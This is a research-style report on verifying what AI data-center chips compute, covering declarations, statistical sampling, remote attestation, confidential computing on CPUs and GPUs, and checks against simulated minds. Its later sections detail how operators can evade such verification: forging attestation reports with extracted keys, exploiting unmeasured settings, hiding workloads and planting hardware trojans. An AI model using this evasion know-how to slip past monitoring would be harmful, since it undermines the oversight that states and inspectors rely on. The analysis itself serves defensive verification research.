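# Verifying what AI chips run: attestation, proof of computation and the case of simulated minds

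## What would a verifier need to know about a chip's work?

Compute verification is the study of how an outsider can check what the chips in a data center have computed without having to trust the owner. The field is young. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the RAND research institute, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) counted only a handful of papers on verifying advanced AI between 2023 and 2025. Much of this work is intended for treaties. If two rival states agree to limit the training of powerful AI models, each will want evidence that the other is keeping to the limit. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to get such evidence, including security features inside the chip, power meters beside it and interviews with staff. They expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until these have been researched and tested much more.

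AI chips are accelerators, a class that includes the graphics processing unit (GPU). A GPU performs the same few operations on many pieces of data at once, whereas an ordinary processor must handle varied and unpredictable instructions, as Gloria Z explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026). AI companies use accelerators mainly for training and inference. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model (its parameters, or weights) until its outputs improve. Inference uses the finished model to produce outputs, such as answers to users' prompts. The same chips can also run other programs, such as weather simulations, and they could presumably simulate a brain if anyone knew how to write the program.

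A further question is whether a verifier could certify that a data center is not running a large population of simulated minds. A simulated mind is a computation, such as an emulated brain, that would have experiences or moral standing if any computation does. Research on verification concerns AI training and inference, so applying it to simulated minds requires extrapolation.

### Who would want such a check

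*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists three purposes of verification between states: detecting violations, deterring them, and letting states show that they are keeping their promises.

The motive for ruling out simulated minds is ethical. In *Three kinds of digital minds governance*, the philosopher Bradford Saad defines "digital minds" as AI systems that merit moral consideration for their own sake because of their potential for morally significant mental states. He distinguishes policies that would prevent the creation of such systems, protect them once they exist, or integrate them into society, and he favors prevention for the near term. One of his reasons is that even people who wanted to treat digital minds well know too little to be in a good position to do it. Another is the conflict described in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*,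 where Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that if people create AI systems that merit moral consideration, they will find it extremely hard both to keep AI from threatening humanity and to avoid mistreating it.

Saad wants the prevention of digital minds to be provisional. In *Provisionally Preventive Digital Minds Governance* he lists conditions that might end it, among them better evidence about which systems are digital minds, international agreements on their treatment, and the endorsement of a deliberative process that would help decide civilization's long-term course. Until people know what sort of future they are heading for, he thinks it better to wait and see, which in effect means putting off steps that would be hard to reverse. Saad allows one exception, because the deliberation might need some digital minds as sources of facts about them or as participants. A verifier would then have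 to tell the few permitted minds from any others, which looks harder than checking that there are none.

In *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban*, Saad discusses taxes, liability, licenses, evaluations before release, and duties to monitor and report, but not checks on hardware. A duty to report is worth little if nobody can check the reports, and compute verification would be a way to check them. Saad also argues that prevention comes in degrees, much as a vaccine can do a lot of good without stopping every case of a disease. By that standard, a check that caught large populations of simulated minds but missed small ones would be worth having.

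### The declaration and its three tests

Suppose a company owns a data center with 10,000 accelerators and tells an outside inspectorate what those chips did over 30 days. The company is the operator (many papers write "prover"), and the inspectorate, which could be a government body or a third party, is the verifier. In its statement, called the declaration, the company says that 6,000 chips trained a language model, 3,000 answered users' prompts and 1,000 ran a weather simulation. Each of these jobs is a workload. Thirty days is 720 hours, so the declaration has to account for 7.2 million chip-hours.

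Verification begins with the operator's own account of what the chips ran, even though the operator is the party under suspicion. Harack and colleagues note that classifying workloads reliably from raw data about hardware use is very difficult, even when nobody is hiding anything. A declaration gives the verifier a limited number of concrete claims to check, each of which can turn out to be false.

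The declaration must pass three tests, which follow the scheme of Baker and colleagues.

- **Accuracy.** The 6,000 chips really did train that language model, with the data and code that the company names.
- **Permission.** The declared work is work that the rules allow. An operator can fail this test with a perfectly honest declaration, for instance by declaring a training run that lacked a required approval.
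- **Completeness.** The declaration leaves out no significant computing. The company must not have used the 10,000 chips for anything else on a large scale, and it must not own another cluster that it never mentioned.

If the declared work is permitted and there is no undeclared work, then all the work is permitted. But an operator who wants to cheat needs to beat only one of the tests, and will pick the one where discovery is least likely. The whole scheme is therefore roughly as strong as its weakest part, although Baker and colleagues add that an operator might also spread small violations over several parts.

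A verifier needs a number to define "significant". Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to computing on the scale of thousands of high-end chips running for several months. They chose that scale to track the most advanced AI development, and partly because small violations are hard to tell from noise with methods that rely on estimates and samples. A threshold for simulated minds would instead have to come from an estimate of how many minds one chip could run. If one chip could run many, a violation far below Baker and colleagues' threshold could matter a great deal.

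### "This ran" and "nothing else ran"

Accuracy and completeness require different kinds of evidence. The company can show that a training run took place by producing the trained model and the records of its training. It has nothing comparable to show that no other program ran on any of the 10,000 chips at any time in the month. Harack and colleagues describe this as an asymmetry in the burden of proof found throughout arms control where, for example, a state can prove that it has a nuclear weapon by detonating one, but no single demonstration proves that it has none.

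For some purposes, it is enough to verify that chips did the work a company declared. A customer who pays for answers from a particular model only needs to know that this model produced them, not what the neighboring chips were doing. But checking compliance with a rule against simulated minds requires accounting for every chip. If a company has 10,000 chips, perfect evidence that 9,000 did what it declared doesn't rule out simulated minds on the other 1,000.

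A verifier can make progress on the negative claim only because computing power is finite. Harack and colleagues point out that if a verifier knows the total, each piece of work it confirms leaves less room for anything else. In the example, once the verifier has accounted for 9,900 chips around the clock, at most 72,000 chip-hours remain in doubt, the work of 100 chips for the month. But the total may be wrong, because the company or its government may have chips that nobody counted. Chip-hours are also an imprecise measure of work, because a training job may leave part of a chip's capacity idle, and a second program could use the rest while the record of the first stays accurate. Baker and colleagues therefore list, among the unsolved problems, how to estimate how fully a given workload should use given hardware.

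### Hashes, commitments, signatures and nonces

Verification would be easier if the verifier could read everything on the chips, but no operator will agree to that. The weights of a leading AI model are among its owner's most valuable secrets, and users' prompts are private. Most schemes therefore rely on a few cryptographic tools that let the operator commit to a fixed set of records now and reveal small parts of it later.

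A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a piece of data of any length. Changing one character of the data produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different pieces of data with the same hash. The operator can therefore commit to its logs by computing the hash of each hour's log and sending the verifier only the hashes. If the verifier later asks for one hour's log, it hashes what it receives and compares the result with the hash it already has. A match shows that the log has not changed since the operator committed to it, but not that the log was true.

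A signer produces a signature with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key signed the message. The verifier also needs to know whose key it is. Without certificates that lead back to the chip's manufacturer, as Gloria Z puts it, the verifier learns only that some key signed. In remote attestation, a chip uses such a key to sign a report on the software loaded on it. A nonce is a random number that the verifier picks for one-time use and requires in the signed answer, so that the operator cannot send an old report from a time when everything was in order.

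*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for whole data centers that uses hashes and commitments. Devices on the cables hash all the data that enters or leaves the building, and the verifier receives only the hashes. It can later demand the underlying data for any of them, which the operator then submits to a secure facility that runs the checks without showing the data to the verifier. The design also shows how much the two claims differ. The paper states that taps on the outside cables stop the results of hidden workloads from getting out but do not directly prevent the workloads. For AI, that may be nearly as good as preventing the workloads, since a secretly trained model is of limited use while it cannot leave the building. This is not true for simulated minds, because whatever they experienced would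 happen inside the building whether or not any data left it.

### Checking a sample

Nobody can inspect 7.2 million records one by one, and nobody needs to. Suppose that each record covers one chip for one hour and that a fraction f of the records is false. A record drawn at random is true with probability 1 − f. If the verifier draws n records independently, all of them are true with probability (1 − f)^n, so the chance of catching at least one false record is

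1 − (1 − f)^n.

With f = 1% and n = 300, this is about 95%. In the example, 1% of the records represents as much work as 100 chips do in the month, and the verifier has looked at one record in 24,000.

The formula does not include the size of the data center. Researchers on cloud storage have used this fact for years. *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, by Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, shows that a customer with a 10,000-block file can detect the corruption of 1% of the blocks with a probability above 99% by checking 460 at random. A smaller f requires more checks. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks find misreporting in 0.1% of records with 96% confidence. As a rule of thumb, 95% confidence takes about 3/f checks, so finding a single misused chip among the 10,000 takes about 30,000. Ateniese and colleagues add redundancy to the file so that the customer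 can repair any damage too slight for sampling to detect. Compute verification has no such repair, because redundancy in the records cannot undo a small undeclared workload that has already run.

The formula also depends on conditions that an operator will try to break. The company must not be able to predict the sample, so it has to commit to all its records before the verifier draws any. The verifier must also be able to recognize a false record. If it recognizes only one in ten, the chance of detection with f = 1% and n = 300 falls from 95% to about 26%. Most importantly, the verifier can only draw records that exist. If the company declares 9,000 chips and omits the other 1,000, every record may be true, in which case no number of checks will find anything wrong. A verifier who knows the true number of chips can demand an entry for each chip in every hour, which forces the company to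 write "idle" for any work it wants to hide. The company then has to file a false record instead of omitting one, but the verifier still needs a way to test whether a chip recorded as idle was idle.

### An operator that must not be caught

A 26% chance of detection may be enough to keep an operator honest. Cryptographers used to work with two kinds of opponent: a "semi-honest" one, who follows the rules but pries into what it sees, and a "malicious" one, who will do anything. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) added one in between, the covert adversary, who is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. They consider this the normal situation in business, politics and diplomacy. Their definition allows some cheating to succeed, but includes a deterrence factor, ε, between 0 and 1. If a strategy would cheat successfully with probability p, the honest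 parties catch it with a probability of at least ε times p.

Their own subject was joint computation on private data, but the reasoning carries over to a data center. Let q be the chance of detection, C the cost of being caught and G the gain from cheating. The operator has reason to stay honest if

q × C > G.

At q = 95%, the penalty need only be slightly larger than the gain, but at q = 26% it must be almost four times as large. Repeated checks help the verifier. An operator that runs the same hidden workload for a year, with an independent 26% risk of detection each month, has less than a 3% chance of escaping every time. Repetition does not help if the method cannot detect that kind of workload at all. The size of the penalty, C, is a political matter. Harack and colleagues stress that cooperation between rivals takes enforcement as well as verification, and if violations carry no penalty,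 verification will not deter them at any value of q.

The inequality assumes that a cheat keeps the gain even when caught. Aumann and Lindell also define a stricter form of security in which a detected cheat gets nothing, and compare the difference to whether a captured bank robber may keep the money. If the operator forfeits the gain, a much smaller penalty is enough. The condition becomes q × C > (1 − q) × G, so at q = 95% the penalty needs to be only about a twentieth of the gain. An AI treaty might come close to this by requiring the operator to delete a model that it trained in secret. With simulated minds there is nothing equivalent to confiscate, because if a population ran for a month before the verifier found it, the minds have already had that month and an operator who wanted them to exist has already got what it wanted.

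## How does a chip report which software it runs?

Remote attestation lets a verifier check part of a declaration without having to trust the operator, because the operator is not supposed to be able to read the key that signs the report. In the running example, the company claims that 3,000 chips answered users' prompts. It could support this claim with signed reports showing that the chips' servers had loaded a particular inference program.

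### From a fused key to a signed report

The manufacturer burns a different secret key into each chip at the factory. As Gloria Z explains, this key certifies separate attestation keys, which sign the reports.

When the operator switches the machine on, its software starts in stages. A small program in read-only memory loads the firmware, the firmware loads a bootloader, the bootloader loads the core of the operating system (the kernel), and only then can an application such as an inference program start. In a measured boot, the machine hashes these components and adds each hash to a register, a small store inside the hardware. Software cannot write a value of its own choosing there. It can only extend the register, which replaces the old value with a hash of that value and the new measurement together:

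R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(component))

Here H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two values end to end. The final value depends on every component and the order in which they started. If the operator substitutes a modified kernel, the register's value differs from then on, and loading the right software afterwards does not restore the expected value.

A measured boot records a modified kernel but lets it run. Secure boot, a related feature, refuses to start software that lacks a valid signature. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), NVIDIA's GPUs apply secure boot to their own firmware, so they run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.

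The verifier can then request a report:

1. The verifier picks a nonce and sends it to the machine.
2. The hardware puts together a report with the measurements, the version of its own firmware and the nonce.
3. The hardware signs the report with its attestation key.
4. The verifier checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates from the attestation key up to the manufacturer's root certificate, which it already has.
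5. The verifier checks that the nonce is the one it sent, that the firmware version has no known security flaws, and that the measurements match those of software it has approved.

Anyone who got hold of an attestation key could sign false reports, a danger that the next section takes up.

### Confidential virtual machines

A report on the software that started is of little use if the operator can alter that software a minute later. On an ordinary cloud server, the operator can easily do this through the hypervisor. This program divides the physical machine into several virtual machines, each with its own operating system, and can read and change the memory of all of them. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates a program from the hypervisor and from whoever runs the machine, and can attest to what it loaded.

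Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX protected a single application. They had little memory, and developers had to write software specially for them. A confidential virtual machine protects a whole operating system and everything on it, so companies can move existing software into one with few changes. The two main versions for data centers are AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes AMD's version. A small separate processor on the same piece of silicon starts before the main cores and generates a new encryption key for each virtual machine. The memory controller uses this key to encrypt the virtual machine's data before sending it to the memory chips. The hypervisor still controls when the virtual machine runs and which memory it gets, and can shut it down at any time, but cannot read its data. Hardware checks detect attempts by the hypervisor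 to swap, replay or move pieces of memory. The small processor also measures the virtual machine's initial contents and signs the attestation report.

Intel's version splits the signing into two steps, as *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes. The TDX module, a trusted component, measures the virtual machine when the hypervisor creates it. The CPU then takes a local report of the measurement and adds a message authentication code, a kind of checksum that requires a secret key. The untrusted hypervisor carries the report to a small protected program called the quoting enclave. The enclave uses the code to check that nobody changed the report on the way, then signs a "quote" that an outsider can verify.

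With either version, the user of a cloud server no longer has to trust the cloud company's administrators or most of its software. Asad and colleagues describe this as replacing trust in many parties with concentrated trust in one, the chip's manufacturer. That may be a poor exchange for a treaty between rival states if the manufacturer is based in one of them.

### How a GPU joins the report

TDX and SEV-SNP protect the CPU, but nearly all the heavy computing in AI happens on GPUs. NVIDIA added a confidential computing mode to its Hopper chips, which include the H100, and extended it in the newer Blackwell chips. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that in this mode, NVIDIA's driver in the confidential virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU first agree on a secret session key. The CPU and GPU encrypt what they send each other, so a device on the cable between them would record only ciphertext.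 The virtual machine then requests the GPU's attestation, which relies on a key that NVIDIA fused into the GPU. Programs can run on the GPU only after this step succeeds.

A verifier wants to check the GPU and CPU together. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes a service that takes the GPU's report and the CPU's measurements together and compares them with a list of known good values. If they match, the model's owner can release the key that decrypts its weights.

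The GPU's part of the bundle covers its identity, firmware and configuration, but doesn't list the programs that ran on it. The verifier has to infer these from the CPU's report, reasoning that the software in the confidential virtual machine sends the GPU its work and that no other virtual machine has access to that GPU at the time. The evidence about what the GPU computed is therefore indirect, and depends on how well the verifier understands the software on the CPU.

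Confidential mode also removes one possible source of direct evidence, the GPU's performance counters, which record how much of each kind of operation the chip carries out. NVIDIA disables them in the full confidential mode because an attacker, like a verifier, could use them to work out what the chip is doing.

Confidential mode slows inference only slightly. NVIDIA tested it on a Blackwell server running the 397-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen 3.5. Across 14 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests, turning on the mode reduced the output per GPU by between 1.0% and 7.5%. This is the manufacturer's own test, and it didn't cover training. Still, the main cryptographic alternative, a zero-knowledge proof that a particular model produced an output, slows inference by several orders of magnitude, according to Gloria Z.

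### How many GPUs one environment can span

NVIDIA had already documented support for confidential computing on more than one GPU when Ansari's survey, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, appeared in April 2026. Relying on an older paper, Ansari states that the technology does not yet support such workloads, and concludes that it suits small checks better than full training runs, which use hundreds or thousands of accelerators.

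The August 2025 white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur describes a mode for Hopper servers in which one confidential virtual machine controls eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them. NVIDIA's announcement of this mode adds that the attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs. The data that the GPUs send each other remains unencrypted. Blackwell servers also allow eight GPUs per virtual machine, but they encrypt this traffic. According to NVIDIA's *Configuring Multi-GPU Passthrough Support*, the verifier therefore no longer has to trust the switches. The feature also seems to work outside NVIDIA, since a user in the developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* reports that their systems with eight Blackwell GPUs work after a driver update.

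NVIDIA advertises that its next generation, Rubin, has a single security domain spanning a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. When NVIDIA announced Rubin at CES 2026, VentureBeat called it the first platform to offer confidential computing at that scale. In June, however, the program of the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) listed challenges for NVIDIA's engineers that included attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one trusted system. Confidential computing across 72 GPUs is so far a product claim, and the available technical documentation and benchmarks cover only eight.

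In the example, the 3,000 inference chips would need 375 environments of eight GPUs, and the 6,000 training chips would need 750. The number could be higher, because one server can run several confidential virtual machines with a single GPU each, according to NVIDIA's release notes from August 2025. A verifier can collect 750 reports without much trouble. But each report covers only its own server, so the verifier would also need evidence that the 750 servers were working on the same training run. The software on each server could provide some of this evidence, for instance by refusing connections from any machine without its own valid report, but the verifier would then have to review that software too.

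### Reading the report from one inference server

Suppose that one of the 375 servers returns a valid report. Its parts support different conclusions.

| Part of the report | What the verifier learns | What it does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce | The hardware signed the report after the verifier's request. | Whether the same software will still be running in an hour |
| Signature and certificates | The key belongs to a CPU that the manufacturer certified. | Where the CPU is, or whether somebody has copied the key |
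| Firmware version | The CPU runs firmware without publicly known flaws. | Whether it has flaws that nobody has published |
| Launch measurement | The virtual machine started from one exact software image. | What that software does |
| GPU evidence | Eight certified GPUs are in confidential mode with approved firmware. | Which programs ran on them, and how busy they were |
| Data added by the software | The software reported a certain hash for the model's weights. | Whether the software computed that hash correctly |

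The launch measurement matters most, and is also the easiest to overrate. Asad and colleagues summarize it as "identity, not behavior". If an image contains a back door, the hardware will still report its hash correctly. To learn how the program behaves, the verifier has to review the source code and confirm that it produces exactly that image. The best way to confirm this is a reproducible build, in which anyone using the same source code and tools gets an identical file. Gloria Z notes that most software cannot yet be built this way. A common substitute is to have a third party, such as the code-hosting service GitHub, build the program and sign a statement about where it came from.

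A program can also send its work elsewhere. Gloria Z gives the example of a user who runs an AI assistant in a TEE on Amazon's cloud service and checks that it is the right program. The assistant's answers come from Anthropic's model Claude, so the program sends every prompt to computers outside the TEE. The attestation is correct, but most of the computing happens on machines it does not cover. An operator could use the same arrangement to run the work of declared chips on undeclared ones. Even if all the work happens on the attested server, the hypervisor could have started a second, unreported environment on the same hardware, and the report would still be valid.

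Attestation was not designed to detect simulated minds. A list of forbidden programs would be useless for this purpose, because the smallest edit to a program would take it off the list. The verifier would instead need a list of approved programs and would have to treat everything else as suspect. It would also have to approve the data that each program accepts. A general inference program runs any compatible model that the operator loads into it, and a weather center may want to run whatever code its scientists wrote that week. If someone expressed a simulated brain as a neural network in a standard format, the inference program would have the same hash as when it runs a chatbot. Only the hash of the weights would differ, so the verifier would have to know which weights to worry about.

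### Unmeasured settings and later changes

The launch measurement covers only what its designers chose to include. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the design of WhatsApp's private processing service, which runs AI on users' data inside confidential virtual machines. According to Gloria Z, the firm put heavy emphasis on incomplete measurement as a source of vulnerabilities. A measurement can leave out small settings that change what a program does: feature flags that turn parts of it on or off, environment variables that the operating system passes to it, and options added to the command that starts it.

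For example, an inference program might keep no record of users' prompts unless a setting called "debug" is on, in which case it writes every prompt to a file. Auditors review the code and approve its hash. If the measurement leaves out the setting, the operator can turn it on without changing the report, and doesn't need to break the hash function or steal a key to do so. Gloria Z suspects that attestation is most likely to fail through gaps like this.

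The same could happen to a verifier of declarations. A setting might determine which model the server loads, how much of the GPU's memory the program uses, or whether it writes a log entry for each job. The measurement would have to include all of these settings.

Model weights must also be hashed carefully. An operator who wants to hide the model's architecture may, for example, hash all the numbers in a layer as one long list. Two different layers can then have the same hash, because the same six numbers can fill a table with 2 rows and 3 columns or one with 3 rows and 2 columns. Hashing the weights too early is also a mistake. Inference programs often convert weights to a less precise format after loading them, so a hash taken before the conversion covers numbers that the model never uses.

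The launch measurement also cannot reflect what happens after launch. An attacker who took control of the kernel after launch could replace programs or alter configuration files without changing the measurement. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a single event at startup, so it doesn't slow down later requests. The verifier could request a new report every hour, with a new nonce each time. Each report would show that the environment still exists, but it would contain the same launch measurement as before.

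Tinfoil, a company that sells private inference, partly addresses this by including in its image a small program that runs before anything else. The launch measurement covers this program and a hash of the configuration file. The program enforces the file's requirements, collects attestations from the GPUs and adds the results to the report that the hardware signs. The verifier therefore checks the settings too, although a flaw in the kernel could still undo these protections after launch. To make such a flaw less likely, designers of private inference services strip the image down to the kernel, a startup program and the application, leaving out tools that could change the running system, such as remote login and software installers.

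### Attesting facts about a model or dataset

An ordinary attestation report identifies the software a chip runs. A regulator may care more about what the software did, for instance whether a company produced a given model by training on a given dataset. Property attestation is meant to certify such facts. A measured program carries out an operation, such as training or testing a model, and hashes its inputs and outputs. The hardware then signs these hashes together with the measurement of the program. The verifier can compare the hashes and the measurement with reference values from an authority it trusts, without seeing the model or the data.

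An earlier system, Laminator, did this inside Intel SGX. Chantasantitam and colleagues consider it efficient for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, but not usable for large language models. Laminator must keep the whole operation inside one small TEE on the CPU, whereas a language model needs GPUs and often more training data than fits into memory. The Pile, a widely used text collection, takes up over 800 gigabytes.

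Their own framework keeps such a dataset on an ordinary disk, outside the protected memory. This creates two difficulties. The operator controls the disk and could change the data at any moment, so a single hash at the beginning would prove little. The program therefore has to hash every record when it reads it. But training programs read records in random order, and an ordinary hash of the same records in a different order gives a different result. The solution is a multiset hash, which depends on which records the program read and how often, but not on their order. In a simple version, the program hashes each record separately and adds up the results:

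H(x₁, …, x_k) = h(x₁) + … + h(x_k) mod n

where h is an ordinary hash function and n is a very large number. The program can update the sum after each record and never needs the whole dataset in memory.

The framework covers dataset preparation, model training, fine-tuning and testing, and conversations with models. Chantasantitam and colleagues built it with Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100 and report an overhead of less than 11% for common operations. This appears to be in addition to the overhead of confidential mode itself, because their stated aim was a low overhead compared with confidential computing on the same machine. They also used a program for analyzing security protocols to check that a dishonest operator cannot produce false attestations, assuming the chips work as intended and nobody attacks them physically.

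This is much better evidence that a declaration is accurate than the hash of an inference program is. In the example, the company could show which dataset the language model came from and which operations produced it. But the operator decides which operations to attest, so a missing attestation may mean that an operation never took place or that the operator chose not to attest it. It is also hard to see how the method could certify that a workload contains no simulated mind. The trusted authority would need reference values for that property, and it could not supply them without an agreed test for such a mind.

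### Who already pays for attestation

Designing and manufacturing new chips takes years, which delays any verification scheme that needs them. Attestation has an advantage because companies are already paying for it to sell private inference, in which an AI service processes users' data without the provider being able to read it.

The most prominent case is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024 for AI tasks too demanding for a phone. Apple at first ran it only on its own chips in its own data centers, then extended it to Google's data centers in 2026. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) describes three layers of hardware trust: NVIDIA's confidential computing on Blackwell GPUs, Intel TDX on the CPUs, and Google's Titan security chip. The expansion kept Apple's existing requirements. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private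 Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* lists them, including that administrators get no special access to a running system, that attackers cannot target a particular user, and that outsiders can check claims about the system.

Google offers similar technology to its customers. Google Cloud says an app can encrypt a prompt so that only the inference server in the TEE can decrypt it, and the answer comes back through the same encrypted channel. WhatsApp and Tinfoil have built services on the same pattern. Some companies also want this technology to protect their models rather than their users. The speech company Deepgram, for example, uses NVIDIA's confidential computing to keep its model weights encrypted while its models run on customers' premises.

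Gloria Z suggests that a verifier could reuse much of what these services have built. A user's app already requests a report, checks the certificates and compares the measurements with published values. An inspector could do the same for every server a company runs, if the company allowed it. The inspector would not have to see any prompts. If the measured software also had to log each job, the same reports would support the declaration.

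But commercial demand funds only part of what a verifier needs. Apple's customers do not need completeness, so companies have little commercial incentive to account for every chip. Confidentiality can even work against the verifier. A confidential virtual machine hides its contents from everyone outside, so it protects an operator running an undeclared workload just as it protects a user asking a private question.

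The commercial products also assume a less dangerous opponent than a verification scheme faces. AMD's design protects against a cloud company's hypervisor but not against physical attacks on the chip, even though the same company usually controls both. Nertney and Mandakolathur likewise list sophisticated physical attacks as outside the scope of NVIDIA's confidential mode. That may be reasonable when Apple rents servers from Google, since Google has a reputation to lose and little to gain from reading a few prompts. But the operator in a verification scheme owns the chips, keeps them in its own building and may have a government's resources behind it.

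## Can the owner of a chip forge its report?

Yes, the owner can forge reports from at least some server processors now in use. Researchers have forged attestation reports that pass the standard checks, and the manufacturers do not plan to fix the physical weaknesses behind most of these forgeries. They designed TEEs for customers who fear the software on a rented machine but have little reason to fear that its owner will take it apart.

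### Whom the designers wanted to keep out

According to Gloria Z, the original threat model for trusted hardware (the list of attacks it should withstand) focuses on software attacks, particularly by dishonest administrators. Locked cages and security cameras normally deter rogue employees from physically attacking the chip. Encrypted memory also gives some physical protection. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) explains that this encryption counters passive attacks, such as removing the memory and analyzing it elsewhere, but not active tampering with a running machine.

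*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) says that monitoring AI chips involves a different threat model because the chips' users could be the attackers. A company with 10,000 accelerators can study one server in a workshop for a year, and if it ruins that server it can try another. It can also start before any treaty exists. Gloria Z mentions advance access to the data center among the advantages that a state trying to cheat might have, along with enormous intelligence services and leverage over hardware vendors.

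A verifier who relies on a signed report assumes that nobody has tampered with the machine, that the manufacturer has not vouched for a false key, and that the chip has no hidden functions. Most cloud customers can accept these assumptions, but a verifier facing a rival state needs evidence for each.

### What researchers have shown

Researchers published three physical attacks on TEEs in 2025. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) reports that WireTap and Battering RAM worked on its third-generation Xeon server processors, and that TEE.fail extended WireTap to the fourth and fifth generations and the Xeon 6. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that the TEE.fail team extracted keys from Intel's and AMD's TEEs with equipment costing under $1,000. The stolen attestation keys also undermined NVIDIA's GPU attestation, which relies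 on the confidential virtual machine on the CPU. An employee of Ritual, a company that uses TEEs, adds in the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* that one forged report with nonsense measurements passed at Intel's highest trust level.

An attacker can sometimes forge reports using software alone, without touching the machine. Shen and Qin (2026) report in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that they extracted the root secret of AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP, this way. With that secret, an attacker can forge valid reports for any firmware version. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ÆPIC Leak, an earlier flaw in Intel's processors that also let attackers forge reports through software.

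Intel says in its announcement that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, and AMD gives the same reason for planning no mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). This position makes sense for the cloud business. The forum post quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on firmware transparency at Google, as saying that confidential computing exists to make the forced disclosure of customers' data too expensive, and that removing the host from the trust boundary altogether was a bad goal. But a verifier cannot wait for a patch because, according to the post, no update can repair the memory encryption, so the weakness will last as long as the hardware.

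In the running example, the company claims that 375 servers ran an approved inference program. If it has extracted their keys, it can send 375 valid reports while the servers run something else, such as a secret training run or, in principle, a population of simulated minds. Checking more reports would not help, because every forged report passes. The verifier can at least require a different certified key for each server. The company would then need a key for each server it wants to lie about, and more employees would probably know about the fraud and be able to report it.

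Newer chips may be harder to attack. Baker and colleagues note that iPhone "jailbreaks", which circumvent secure boot, were common in the early 2010s, but the publicly known methods now work only on phones that have gone years without an update. But they also note that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security hardware, and that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says it is unclear how well current AI chips would withstand a determined opponent, and concludes that a verification scheme could need new chips.

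### False reports from the manufacturer

Even if nobody could break the chip, the verifier would still have to trust its manufacturer. The verifier believes a report because a chain of certificates links it to Intel, AMD or NVIDIA. Gloria Z points out that anyone who has a chip's key, or can certify a new key, can in principle produce a valid report with any measurements, without having the chip. She finds this the hardest part of TEE hardware to accept.

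*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* makes the same point about a manufacturer that colludes with a spy agency, because the design would not stop them from issuing valid reports for a fake TEE. The survey adds that they could not necessarily read the contents of a genuine TEE that was already running. That limit may reassure a customer who wants privacy, but it does not protect a verifier from fake reports, which are the verifier's main concern.

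Suppose the United States and China agree to limit training, and data centers in both countries use processors from American companies. China must trust those companies not to certify false reports for an American data center, even if the US government tells them to. The United States has less reason to doubt reports from Chinese data centers, but a Chinese operator may fear that the manufacturer will fabricate evidence of a violation. If China switches to its own chips, the United States must likewise trust Chinese manufacturers not to certify false reports for Chinese data centers.

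A government may have legal means to pressure a manufacturer. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* notes that the US government issued over 11,000 national security letters in 2023, which demand records and require the recipient to keep the demand secret. The author thinks such a letter could make Intel or AMD hand over the keys of individual chips, but calls this speculative because it assumes the companies keep the necessary key material.

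The manufacturer usually also signs firmware updates, so it could sign one that misreports what a chip has loaded. Baker and colleagues suggest a procedure for revoking stolen or misused keys. Revocation limits the damage once the verifier learns of the misuse, but a manufacturer that cooperates with its government has no reason to tell anyone.

### Proving that a chip has no hidden circuit

A chip could also contain an undocumented circuit that leaks the signing key, or that reports an approved measurement whenever it receives a certain signal. Testing the chip from the outside is unlikely to reveal the circuit, because the chip would behave normally until the signal came.

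Baker and colleagues describe how examiners could inspect the inside of a chip. The examiners would remove its layers one at a time, scan each with an electron microscope and compare the result with the layout that the designer disclosed. They would then have to confirm that the layout matches the circuit design and that the design has no back door. The examination destroys the chip. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, so scanning them all at the same time requires a separate copy of the chip for each layer.

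If the designer put the circuit into every chip, examiners need to take apart only one, provided they can recognize the circuit among billions of transistors. If a factory added it to only 1% of the chips, they would have to take apart about 300 to have a 95% chance of including an altered one. At $30,000 each, the price Baker and colleagues use for an H100, those chips would cost $9 million. That is a small sum for a treaty between great powers, but the result still depends on how well the examiners can recognize tampering. Baker and colleagues cite work suggesting that this kind of examination may find even hidden analog circuits, and they propose scanning only certain parts, such as the security module, to save time. However, researchers have built hidden functions by changing only the impurities in the silicon, and such changes are very hard to detect even with an electron microscope.

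### Electronics that two rivals can trust

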